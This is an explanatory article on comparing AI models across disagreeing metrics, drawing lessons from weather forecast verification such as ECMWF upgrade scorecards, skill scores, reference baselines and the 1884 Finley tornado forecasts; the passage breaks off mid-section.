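# Comparing AI models across many metrics, with lessons from forecast verification

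## What does "better" mean when the scores disagree?

AI evaluation tests how AI models behave. Most of the models that developers now compare are language models, which reply to text with text and run chatbots and coding assistants. Evaluators test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 programming tasks, each marked as solved or not. A metric is the rule that turns a model's behaviour on a test into a number, such as the share of tasks solved or the share of dangerous requests answered. Developers usually publish many metrics with each new model, some about capability and some about safety. When two models are close in strength, each tends to do better on some of the metrics, and whoever reports the result has to decide which metrics to combine, which to report separately and which differences are real.

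Meteorologists have long faced the same decision, because a new version of a weather model can improve some forecasts and worsen others. They approach it with methods from forecast verification, the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces a turning point in the field's history to an 1884 paper on tornado forecasts. *Forecast verification*, an online guide maintained by an international working group of meteorologists, gives three reasons for the practice: to monitor how good forecasts are, to find out what is wrong with them, and to learn in what ways one forecast system is better than another. AI evaluators share the third aim.

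### An invented comparison

Models A and B below do not exist, and neither does the older reference model. All the figures are invented.

| Metric | Test items | Better score | Model A | Model B | Older reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 500 | Higher | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Software repair tasks solved | 300 | Higher | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 200 | Higher | 70% | 75% | 60% |
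| Long-document questions answered correctly | 400 | Higher | 81% | 80% | 76% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | Lower | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,000 | Lower | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Model A scores better on four of the six metrics, but Model B is ahead in mathematics and answers fewer harmful requests. A software company would probably lean towards A, while someone running a public chatbot might look at the harmful requests first, and both would be reading the table correctly.

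### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. We can judge this without deciding which metrics matter most. In the invented table, Model A dominates the older reference model because it is better on all six metrics. Model B also dominates the reference model, although the two tie on harmless requests refused. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

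Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, use a stricter rule, under which one model dominates another only if it is better on every metric. Model A would still dominate the older model because it is ahead on all six rows, but Model B would not because of its tie. Shan et al. use this rule because a user who cares only about the tied metric has no performance reason to discard either model, and can choose on price or availability.

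*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out that dominance is transitive: if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. Any finite group of models therefore contains at least one that no other dominates. However, dominance holds only among results from the same evaluation context. If one laboratory allows its model more attempts or uses a different prompt, comparing its score with a rival's is meaningless.

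One model seldom dominates all the others. Suppose two models are equally good overall, ties never occur, and each metric is an independent coin toss between them. The chance that one of them wins on every metric is then 1 in 4 with three metrics and 1 in 512 with ten. Real metrics are not independent, since a stronger model tends to do better on nearly all of them, so dominance is more common in practice. Adding metrics still makes it rarer, because a new metric can break an existing dominance relation but can create one only between models that tied on all the others. Dominance also does not depend on the size of the differences, so a loss of a tenth of a point on one metric blocks it, however large the gains on the others.

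Shan and colleagues applied this to actual models, using three public collections of votes from Arena, a service where people see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and choose the better one. They sorted the votes by kind of task and worked out how often each model won on each kind. Of 35 chat models compared on five kinds of task, three remained after removing every model that another model beat on all five. The same test left three of 12 models that handle images, compared on eight categories, and five of eight models that search the web, compared on nine kinds of query. Dominance therefore ruled out most of the chat models but could not rank the three that remained. The web-search result deserves less weight because it comes from 4,305 voting records, or roughly 120 for each model on each kind of query, so a lucky lead on one kind could keep a weak model in the set.

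A recent comparison of program code came closer to a single winner. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models write programs in seven programming languages, then measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of the 9,455 correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other beat by a statistically significant margin (one larger than chance alone would usually produce) on any of the three metrics. A single winner is more likely when metrics overlap, as these do, since a program that runs longer generally uses more energy. But the ranking varied by language. On 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra did in the other five languages. Adding price as a fourth metric would also change the result, because the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost the least of all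 13 models to run on those problems.

Rua and colleagues account for chance by ignoring differences that are not significant, which seems sensible but can make comparisons inconsistent. X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, while X is clearly better than Z. *Beyond Leaderboards* therefore keeps the exact definition of dominance when selecting its surviving models and reports the uncertainty alongside them. Both approaches produce a shortlist. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which weighs the precision of small models against their time, memory and energy use, describes the method as a decision aid and says it should not be used to pick a single best model.

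### Similar totals, different profiles

Many readers see only a total, not the separate scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) shows how much a total can conceal. It introduces BenchHub, which merges 54 benchmarks and labels each test item by subject, by the skill it requires, and by whether it depends on knowledge of a particular culture. A language model assigns these labels and gets the subject right about 87% of the time. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 32,954 English items and ranked them within each category.

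A model's rank depended a good deal on the category. The median gap between a model's best and worst rank, out of 15 places, was five by subject, three by skill and two by cultural specificity. There were six subjects, three skills and only two cultural labels, and more categories give a model more chances of an unusually high or low rank, so these gaps don't show that subject matters most. In a more direct comparison, between Science and Art & Sports, 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) changed order. Some of those pairs were presumably close in both subjects, so a small difference was enough to reverse them.

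Models with nearly equal totals can still differ considerably within subjects. Among pairs of models within five percentage points of each other overall, the median difference in total accuracy was 1.24 points, but the average difference within a subject had a median of 4.70 points. The difference in totals is smaller because one model's lead in some subjects cancels the other's lead elsewhere. Such differences can change which model a buyer chooses. When the researchers assembled a test for a legal chatbot, using legal questions that required reasoning and free-form answers, the model that had ranked first on a general mixture of subjects fell to second. The 15 models were small and medium-sized ones from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Olmo families, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current systems, although opposing leads cancel in a total for any pair of models.

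### One set of forecasts, two winners

In weather forecasting, scores can disagree even when the forecasts are of a single quantity at a single place. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) examined 590 forecasts of the day's highest temperature in Oklahoma City, all made 12 to 24 hours ahead. Two of the forecast systems were statistical, one built on the LFM and the other on the NGM, both American weather models.

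There are several ways to summarise 590 errors. The mean error is their plain average, in which a forecast 20 degrees too warm and another 20 degrees too cold cancel out. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and averages the sizes. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

Here each e is a forecast minus the observed value, and N is the number of forecasts. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. Brooks and Doswell illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who each make ten forecasts. The first is wrong by 1 degree every time, while the second is exactly right nine times and wrong by 10 degrees once. Both have a mean absolute error of 1 degree, but the first has an RMSE of 1 degree and the second has an RMSE of 3.16 degrees.

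The scores also disagreed on the real forecasts. The LFM system had the lower mean absolute error, 3.35 degrees Fahrenheit against 3.38, but the NGM system had the lower RMSE, 4.37 against 4.48. This happened because the LFM forecasts were exactly right on more days than the NGM forecasts (66 against 57) but also missed by more than 10 degrees on more days (20 against 14). Which system is better depends on how much large errors matter to the person using it.

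The human forecasters at the local office of the National Weather Service had the lowest mean absolute error (2.80 degrees) and the lowest RMSE (3.80 degrees). They did not dominate the other methods, though, because their forecasts ran 0.49 degrees too warm on average, while the crudest method in the study, repeating the previous day's high, had a mean error of only 0.15 degrees. That method typically missed by more than 6 degrees, but about equally in both directions, which shows that a valid metric can favour a forecast nobody should use.

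### Three kinds of goodness

Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, thought that much of the argument over good and bad forecasts came from people using those words to mean different things. In *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), he separated three meanings of "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

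A forecast can do well on one of the three and badly on another. The guide *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value. Its opposite example is a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong places. The model scores badly on most standard metrics, yet a forecaster preparing a public weather forecast may find it very useful. Benchmarks for AI models mostly measure quality in Murphy's sense. Consistency is harder to assess. Brooks and Doswell could not assess it because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements, and an evaluator who sees only a model's answers is in much the same position.

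Quality has several parts, which Murphy called attributes. Brooks and Doswell count ten in Murphy's essay, but the guide lists the nine below. The examples are illustrative.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gap between the average forecast and the average observation | Forecasts run half a degree too warm |
| Association | Strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations | Warmer forecasts go with warmer days |
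| Accuracy | Closeness of individual forecasts to what happened | The typical miss is 3 degrees |
| Skill | Accuracy relative to a reference forecast | Errors are smaller than those from repeating yesterday's weather |
| Reliability | Agreement between a given forecast and the average outcome after it | Rain falls on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast |
| Resolution | Difference in outcomes after different forecasts | Rain is far commoner after a 70% forecast than after a 20% one |
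| Sharpness | Tendency to forecast extreme values | Forecasts of 5% and 95% are frequent |
| Discrimination | Difference in forecasts before different outcomes | High rain forecasts are commoner before wet days than before dry ones |
| Uncertainty | Variability of the weather itself | A changeable spring is harder to forecast than a settled summer |

Uncertainty describes the weather, and its nearest counterpart in AI is the difficulty of a benchmark. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so a forecast can be sharp and wrong. Most of the other attributes also apply to any model that states how confident it is. A model that is right nine times in ten when it claims 90% confidence has good reliability. The share of tasks solved, an accuracy metric, doesn't measure reliability, and neither does any row in the invented table.

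Improving one attribute can damage another. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a tutorial for people who test weather models, describes a researcher who sees high bias and low reliability in one statistic and tries to correct them. A second statistic might have shown that accuracy and resolution were good, and that the correction would make them worse. Murphy reports that the relationship between forecast quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as a quality score rises if the score captures too few of the attributes.

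### Why weather forecasting is a useful comparison

Forecasters have had unusually good conditions for working this out. Weather centres issue new forecasts every day and soon learn what happened, so they can repeat the same comparison hundreds of times. They also predict many variables at many lead times, and Brooks and Doswell argue that a complete picture of the state of forecasting would require checking all of them. Rival systems often differ only slightly, as the LFM and NGM systems did when their mean absolute errors were 0.03 degrees apart. The forecasts also matter to people, and Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give examples that range from a commuter with an umbrella to a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city.

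Like weather forecasters, AI evaluators have many metrics, small differences and real decisions to make, but it is harder for them to get new test data. Tomorrow's weather is new to every forecast model, while a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, some of which may have appeared with their answers in a model's training data. Forecasters can gather more evidence by waiting for another season, but evaluators have to write more questions and judge whether those questions resemble the work that people will give the model.

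## How do weather centres report an upgrade that improves some forecasts and worsens others?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) regularly upgrades its main forecast model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each version is called a cycle and has a code such as 49r1 or 50r1. A new cycle usually makes some forecasts better and others worse. ECMWF reports these changes on a scorecard, a grid that shows, for each metric, whether the new cycle is better or worse than the old one and whether the difference is statistically significant.

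### The layout of a scorecard

The card that ECMWF published for cycle 41r2 compares it with its predecessor, 41r1, over the first eleven months of 2015. It has 94 rows in four blocks, one each for Europe, the tropics, and the northern and southern hemispheres outside the tropics. Each row is a variable, often at a particular height. Meteorologists give heights as air pressures in hectopascals (hPa), and pressure falls with altitude, so 850 hPa is roughly 1.5 km up, 500 hPa is roughly 5.5 km and 100 hPa is roughly 16 km. Temperature has separate rows for 850, 200 and 100 hPa. Other rows cover weather at ground level, such as rainfall over 24 hours.

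The columns are scores. One is the RMSE, and rainfall has its own score, SEEPS. Another is the anomaly correlation, which measures whether a forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. To calculate it, subtract the normal value for the time of year from the forecast at each point on the map, do the same for the weather that followed, and correlate the two sets of departures. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* gives a formula that amounts to this:

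r = Σ w(f − f̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ w(f − f̄)² × Σ w(a − ā)²]

Here f is the forecast departure from normal, a is the actual departure, f̄ and ā are their averages over the region, and w is the weight of each point. If the forecast pattern matches the actual pattern perfectly, r = 1. Because the formula subtracts the averages, a forecast that is 2 degrees too warm everywhere can still have a correlation of 1, even though its RMSE is 2 degrees. An upgrade can therefore improve one of these metrics and worsen the other.

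Each cell contains a string of symbols, one for each lead time, so a reader can see whether a gain on day 2 has disappeared by day 7.

Many variables appear twice because there are two ways to establish what the weather was. One is to use an analysis, which is a centre's best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, made by combining observations with a short forecast. The other is to use the observations themselves, from balloons, weather stations and buoys.

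*The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes the drawbacks of verifying forecasts against either analyses or observations. An analysis covers the globe, but a new cycle often changes the analysis as well as the forecast. If the new analysis follows the observations more closely, short-range forecasts may fit it less well than before, and the scorecard will show a loss even though the analysis has become more realistic. Observations cluster on populated land and are sparse over the oceans and the poles. When ECMWF tested cycle 45r1, buoys and satellites seemed to give contradictory results for ocean waves because of where the buoys were.

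### The symbol rule

The legend of the 41r2 card defines the symbols by comparing two numbers, d and s. The difference in score, d, is positive when the new cycle is better. s measures the width of the confidence interval, a range around d that allows for chance. The examples below are illustrative and assume s is 0.2%.

| d divided by s | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Better, highly significant | Error falls by 0.7% |
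| 1 to 3 | Better, significant | Error falls by 0.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Better, not significant | Error falls by 0.15% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | No real difference | Error changes by 0.05% |
| −0.5 to −1 | Worse, not significant | Error rises by 0.15% |
| −1 to −3 | Worse, significant | Error rises by 0.3% |
| Below −3 | Worse, highly significant | Error rises by 0.7% |

The legend defines s as the width of the interval, but the cut-offs are consistent only if s is half the width. The interval then runs from d − s to d + s, and it lies wholly above zero when d is greater than s, which explains the cut-off of 1. Under the legend's definition, a gain is highly significant if the whole interval lies above zero by more than the interval's own height. That height is 2s, so d − s must be greater than 2s, which means d must be greater than 3s.

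These symbols don't show the size of a change. With enough forecasts, a gain of 0.1% can be highly significant and still be too small to matter. On ECMWF's 2026 cards, the strength of the colour shows the size of the difference, and a frame around the cell marks significance. The cards also grade significance by confidence level (50%, 95% and 99.7%) instead of by d/s. If the older intervals were 95% intervals, the new top grade requires a difference of only about three standard errors instead of nearly six, so the numbers of top grades on old and new cards are not comparable.

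Blue means better and red means worse. Purple and green mark quantities where more is not necessarily better, such as how much the forecasts vary.

### Cycle 50r1

ECMWF replaced cycle 49r1 with 50r1 on 12 May 2026. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, by Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, had presented two scorecards for the new cycle some months earlier. One uses more than 420 forecasts and covers the control forecast, a single run from the best estimate of current conditions. The other uses more than 117 forecasts and covers the ensemble, a set of 50 runs with small variations in their starting conditions and physics. The spread of the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The ensemble scorecard includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of predictions with what happened. A lower CRPS is better, and an ensemble can score worse because its runs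 are too spread out, too close together or wrong on average.

Both cards are mostly blue. The table lists the main changes with ECMWF's explanations. The explanation for humidity comes from *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, a later presentation to users by Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026).

| Forecast | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator | Up to 15% better | Less vertical mixing and a revised treatment of atmospheric waves |
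| Tropical temperature and wind at 850 and 250 hPa | Up to 7% better | New aerosol data, revised convection and a reordering of the physics |
| Cloud cover, dew point and wind over the sea | 1–2% better | Largely changes to the model's physics |
| Relative humidity at 250 hPa | About 2% worse | Revised convection |
| Geopotential height at 50 hPa (the altitude where pressure falls to that value) | Up to 15% worse | Mainly a shift in the average caused by the new aerosol data |
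| Temperature at 2 metres in the tropics | 1–2% worse | Land slightly too cold after physics changes, including the aerosol data |

The new aerosol data and the revised convection each contributed to both gains and losses, so ECMWF couldn't have removed either change to avoid the losses without giving up some of the gains.

In ECMWF's cycle 50r1, the RMSE of the ensemble's average forecast improved by 1–2% for rainfall and 10-metre wind, but the CRPS worsened by up to 3%. For wind, this was largely the result of a deliberate correction. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier cycle 49r1 had improved the CRPS for wind by 12% on the first day of northern winter forecasts, partly by increasing the spread. After the launch, ECMWF noticed that some individual runs were predicting rather extreme winds, so in 50r1 it reduced the spread by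 15% and accepted a worse score.

Polichtchouk and colleagues also checked whether these losses were real. A weather station measures conditions at one spot, while a model predicts an average over an area several kilometres wide, so the two would differ even if the forecast were perfect. After they allowed for this, the loss for wind almost disappeared and the loss for rainfall halved. The correction is reasonable, but they report it only for the two variables whose CRPS had worsened, and it might have reduced some of the gains too. They attribute the remaining loss to a shift towards lighter rain. Chevallier and colleagues split the rainfall score by amount and found that 50r1 was better for more than 10 mm a day, so a flood forecaster might prefer it despite its worse overall score.

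The two accounts disagree on some figures. The presentation reports that RMSE for geopotential height at 50 hPa rose by only 0.5–1% and that the correlation improved. The earlier figure of 15% was a maximum, which may explain part of the difference. The presentation reports a larger loss for tropical temperature in the ensemble than the other account does, at 1–5%. Both sources report the losses, but the press release (ECMWF, 2026) lists only improvements and new products.

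### A learned model against a physics-based one

The IFS calculates the weather from physical equations. ECMWF also runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which was trained on decades of past analyses to predict the weather. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) compares the ensemble versions of the two systems on a scorecard, although neither is an upgrade of the other.

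AIFS is better than the IFS for most variables in the upper air, by up to 25%. It is also better for temperature at 2 metres at every lead time, and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast. The IFS is better for wind at 10 metres and temperature at 100 hPa. At short lead times, AIFS can look worse than the IFS when the comparison uses IFS analyses, but not when it uses observations from balloons and weather stations. An IFS analysis contains a short IFS forecast, which probably gives the IFS an advantage in the first comparison.

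Some faults are hard to see in average scores. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS produces traces of rain in deserts, usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours, and cloud fields that look blocky. ECMWF therefore refers users to lists of known problems as well as to the scorecards. According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS, and it predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to make them too weak. This is a more serious fault, because emergency planners need to know how strong a storm will be as well as where it will go. By July 2026 ECMWF had a prototype correction that substantially reduces the problem, according to its paper *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

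*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the AIFS and IFS ensembles without statistical correction and found the IFS substantially better at every lead time it examined. After correction, the gap was much smaller and mostly significant only at short lead times. Different choices of variables, places and dates may explain some of the disagreement with ECMWF's card, so a claim that one system is better needs to include those details.

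### The decision to adopt an upgrade

No number of blue cells triggers adoption. Buizza and colleagues list three grounds on which ECMWF may judge a new cycle ready:

- it improves the forecasts;
- it makes the simulated Earth system more realistic;
- it includes new forecast products that could help users.

ECMWF considers all three, but a cycle doesn't have to meet them all. ECMWF can adopt a cycle that has a small or neutral effect on the scores if it contains features that could lead to later improvements. One reason is that forecast models contain errors that cancel each other out. Suppose a model has too little cloud, which makes the ground too warm, and too much evaporation, which makes it too cold. Correcting only the cloud would make the temperature forecasts worse until someone corrected the evaporation. A centre that rejected every change that made some forecasts worse could never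 make the first correction, and Buizza and colleagues warn that development would stagnate.

It is also difficult to pick out the good parts of a cycle at the end. Researchers first test their changes separately at low resolution, then merge them in stages. By the time full-resolution tests begin, the cycle contains about 100 contributions. ECMWF then runs the new cycle alongside the current one before switching. The final scorecard covers the whole package, and faults that appear only at full resolution are harder to trace.

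*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses two scorecards to compare AIFS Single v2, which makes one forecast instead of an ensemble, with version 1.1. On the first, version 1.1 starts from the old IFS analysis and version 2 from the new 50r1 analysis. Version 2 is better on most measures over the first five days, but its errors for temperature at 2 metres in the Arctic are up to 30% larger. On the second, both versions start from the 50r1 analysis, and version 2 compares much more favourably. Users could see from the first scorecard how the service would change. The second was more relevant to ECMWF's decision, because the old analysis was about to be replaced and the alternative to version 2 was to run version 1.1 on the new one.

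Version 2 also smooths its forecasts less, which makes RMSE and anomaly correlation slightly worse. These metrics penalise a forecast that places a sharp storm 100 km from its true position twice, once for the storm it predicted and once for the storm it missed. They penalise a forecast of a vague area of bad weather less. Chantry and colleagues consider the sharper version more useful even though it scores lower. They may well be right, but the three grounds don't limit how much worse a score can get, and ECMWF applies them to its own models. Outsiders can at least check its judgement against the published cards.

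### Headline scores and shared definitions

A scorecard with hundreds of cells is too detailed for following progress over decades. ECMWF has considered a weighted index unsuitable for this because it can distort priorities. Instead, it tracks two primary and six supplementary headline scores. Both primary scores measure how far ahead forecasts remain useful in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. One is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa geopotential height falls to 80%. The other is the lead time at which the ensemble's skill in predicting 850 hPa temperature, based on CRPS, falls to 25%.

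ECMWF agrees its headline scores with its member states. A subgroup of the states' technical advisory committee recommended two more, as Haiden, Richardson and colleagues describe in *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*. One is the share of five-day forecasts of 2-metre temperature with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 degrees. This score captures occasional bad failures that an average would obscure. It was about 3% in the 2025 evaluation report, down from 7% twenty years earlier.

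Headline scores are less useful than scorecards for judging a single upgrade. On the ensemble scorecard for 49r1, CRPS and anomaly correlation each improved in 73% of comparisons, but the 500 hPa headline score did not clearly improve, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for comparisons between centres. In 2011 it made ECMWF the lead centre for checking single forecasts, and ECMWF collects the standard scores from the other centres and publishes comparisons. The required scores for most variables are the mean error, the RMSE and, for comparisons with analyses, the anomaly correlation. In comparisons with analyses, the rules also weight each grid point by the cosine of its latitude, because grid points are closer together towards the poles. A point at 60 degrees north therefore counts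 half as much as one on the equator. There is a similar standard for ensembles, under which centres exchange scores every month, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency. Because of these rules, a centre that forecast wind badly in a given year can't leave wind out of the exchange or choose a more favourable score for it.

The rules still give some centres an advantage, since each centre may use its own analysis as the truth, and a smoother analysis can lower its RMSE without improving its forecasts. For tropical winds at 850 hPa, Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF did not rank first at short lead times when centres were scored against their own analyses, but had the smallest overall error against observations.

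### WeatherBench 2 and the missing rules for AI models

Technology companies entering weather forecasting adopted much of this system. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* uses many metrics to compare learned and physics-based weather models from several organisations, including Google itself, Huawei and ECMWF. Its headline scorecards show each model's global error relative to the IFS, using RMSE for single forecasts and CRPS for ensembles. Google is both organiser and competitor, but the evaluation code and data are public, and the scorecards closely follow the routine checks already used by weather agencies and the WMO. Global scores could easily hide a loss confined to one region, such as the one AIFS v2 suffered in the Arctic.

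A scorecard would suit AI models in general, but AI evaluation has no equivalent of the WMO. Independent groups run benchmarks, but developers choose which results to include in their own announcements. In the invented comparison, Model A's developer could leave out mathematics and harmful requests. Model A would then be ahead on all four remaining rows and appear to dominate Model B, even though every published figure was correct. Model B's developer could publish only the two rows that Model A's developer left out and claim that Model B dominates.

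Agreeing on the rows would also be harder than it was for weather. Temperature at 850 hPa is the same quantity for every centre, but two developers can both report the share of harmful requests answered while using different requests and judging them by different standards. An AI developer could still follow one of ECMWF's practices without an outside authority. ECMWF's annual evaluation reports keep a consistent set of plots from year to year, and a developer could likewise keep the same rows from one release to the next, so that readers would notice if one disappeared.

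## Better than what? How does a reference baseline change the result?

An ECMWF upgrade scorecard compares a new cycle with the one it replaces, so the old cycle is the reference baseline, meaning the forecast we judge a score against. A different baseline can make an impressive result look poor. Meteorologists learned this in 1884, when a set of tornado forecasts was 96.6% correct but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct more often.

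### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the weather map and judged whether conditions in each district were favourable for tornadoes, usually over an eight-hour period. Murphy adds up the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
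|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which over the three months was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

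A forecaster who never predicts a tornado is no help to anyone who needs a warning. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from CAWCR, the Australian research centre that hosts the guide *Forecast verification*, shows that Finley predicted slightly more than half of the tornadoes, but that 72% of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

Within six months Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed a measure that gives no credit for lucky guesses. Peirce's, the simplest, is the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he predicted one, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Gilbert's measure gives 0.216 and Doolittle's gives 0.142. Random forecasts score about 0 on all three, so the critics agreed that Finley had some ability, though not on how much.

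### The skill score

The usual modern measure is the skill score. Let E be a model's error and E_ref the baseline's error on the same cases. The model removes E_ref − E of the error, and dividing by E_ref gives the share it removes:

skill = (E_ref − E) / E_ref = 1 − E / E_ref

A perfect model scores 1, a model that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0, with no lower limit. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) gives a general form of this score that also works for metrics that count successes. It divides the model's gain over the baseline by the gain a perfect forecast would achieve.

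Finley made 95 errors. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have made 51, so against that baseline Finley's skill was 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. A forecaster who predicted tornadoes on 100 of the 2,803 occasions, chosen at random, would have made about 147 errors, and against that baseline Finley's skill was 1 − 95/147 = 0.36. The choice of baseline determines whether the same forecasts look skilled.

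Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction, which depends on how common the event is and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed tornado counts as much as L false alarms. For Finley's data, the best naive strategy is never to predict a tornado until L reaches about 54. The errors from that strategy total 51L and Finley's total 72 + 23L, so Finley does better once L exceeds about 2.6. Above 54, the best naive strategy is to predict a tornado every time, which produces 2,752 false alarms, and Finley does better than that until L reaches about 117. Most people would consider a missed tornado much worse than 2.6 false alarms, so his forecasts were probably more useful than Gilbert's comparison suggests.

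### Chance, climatology and persistence

Meteorologists mostly choose among three simple baselines.

| Baseline | Forecast | When it is too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random forecasts | Nearly always, because anyone who knows the local climate can do better |
| Climatology | The long-term average for the place and season | A few hours ahead, when today's weather is a better guide |
| Persistence | No change from the latest observation | Several days ahead, or in changeable weather |

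The verification guide at CAWCR advises that chance is usually not the best baseline in meteorology and that climatology or persistence may be better. H. H. Clayton had made a similar point in 1889, as Murphy recounts. Clayton thought everyone ought to know their local climate, so forecasts have value only if they are more successful than a statement of well-known climatic facts. He also objected that Gilbert had calculated the chance baseline from the frequency of tornadoes during the test itself instead of from earlier records. A multiple-choice benchmark can have the same problem. If C is the correct answer to 35% of the questions, then "always answer C" scores 35%, but only someone who has seen the answer key would know to choose C.

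Jewson and Ziehmann (2018), in *Five guidelines for the evaluation of site-specific medium range probabilistic temperature forecasts*, set a higher standard than any of the three baselines. They argue that a forecast should be called useful only if it beats an appropriate simpler model, and that the comparison should test one thing at a time. Comparing an ensemble's probabilities with a single forecast, for example, mixes the question of whether probabilities are better than single values with the question of whether an ensemble is a good way to produce them. An AI developer makes the same mistake by comparing a new model that can search the web with an old model that can't.

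### Two islands where nobody can forecast the weather

A baseline can also be too easy to beat because it covers a mixture of cases. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw a temperature at random from the island's usual range. They simulated 40,000 days of such forecasts and calculated three common scores for whether the temperature would be above zero. When both islands had the same climate, all three scores were about zero, as they should be. But as they made one island warmer and the other colder, the scores rose towards 1, even though the forecasts still contained no information about any particular day.

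A simpler, invented example shows the same problem. It rains on 90% of days on a wet island and 10% of days on a dry one. A forecaster who always predicts rain on the wet island and dry weather on the dry one is wrong on 10% of days. If we pool the islands, it rains on half of all days, so a baseline that makes the same forecast everywhere is wrong half the time, and the forecaster's skill appears to be 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. If each island has its own baseline, the baseline is also wrong on 10% of days, and the skill is 1 − 10/10 = 0.

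The effect can be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of U.S. forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain a day with the equitable threat score, a modern name for Gilbert's measure. Pooling all the places gave a score of about 0.415. When they instead sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size, the score was about 0.28. Pooling gives more weight to places where such rain is common, and here those places also had the best scores.

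This also affects comparisons between models. If most of a score comes from differences in climate, two models will both do well and the gap between them will shrink. Hamill and Juras recommend calculating scores separately for each climate, or choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a day in the hottest tenth for that location. Scoring each climate separately leaves fewer forecasts in each group, so the scores are less certain. They also advise checking that a forecast based only on climatology scores zero.

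AI evaluators create the same problem when they pool easy and hard test items. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 easy questions right and 10% of 500 hard ones, and evaluators ask it to predict which of its answers are correct. It predicts "correct" for every easy question and "wrong" for every hard one. Those predictions are right 90% of the time, a skill of 0.80 against a baseline that makes the same prediction for every question. They separate easy questions from hard ones, which may be useful, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group, so they wouldn't help a user who asks only hard questions.

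Pooling can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model reduces errors from 4% to 1% on easy questions, but both models are wrong 80% of the time on an equal number of hard ones. The new model's skill against the old one is 0.75 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones. The pooled error falls only from 42% to 40.5%, a skill of 0.04, because nearly all the errors come from the hard questions. A user who mostly asks easy questions would notice a much larger improvement than the pooled skill suggests.

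### Baselines for an AI model

Someone evaluating an AI model can compare it with guessing, an earlier model, human experts or a fixed reference system. The choice greatly changes the result for the long-document questions in the invented comparison, where Model A answers 81% correctly and Model B 80%. Suppose human experts score 90% and guessing scores 25%, because each question has four options.

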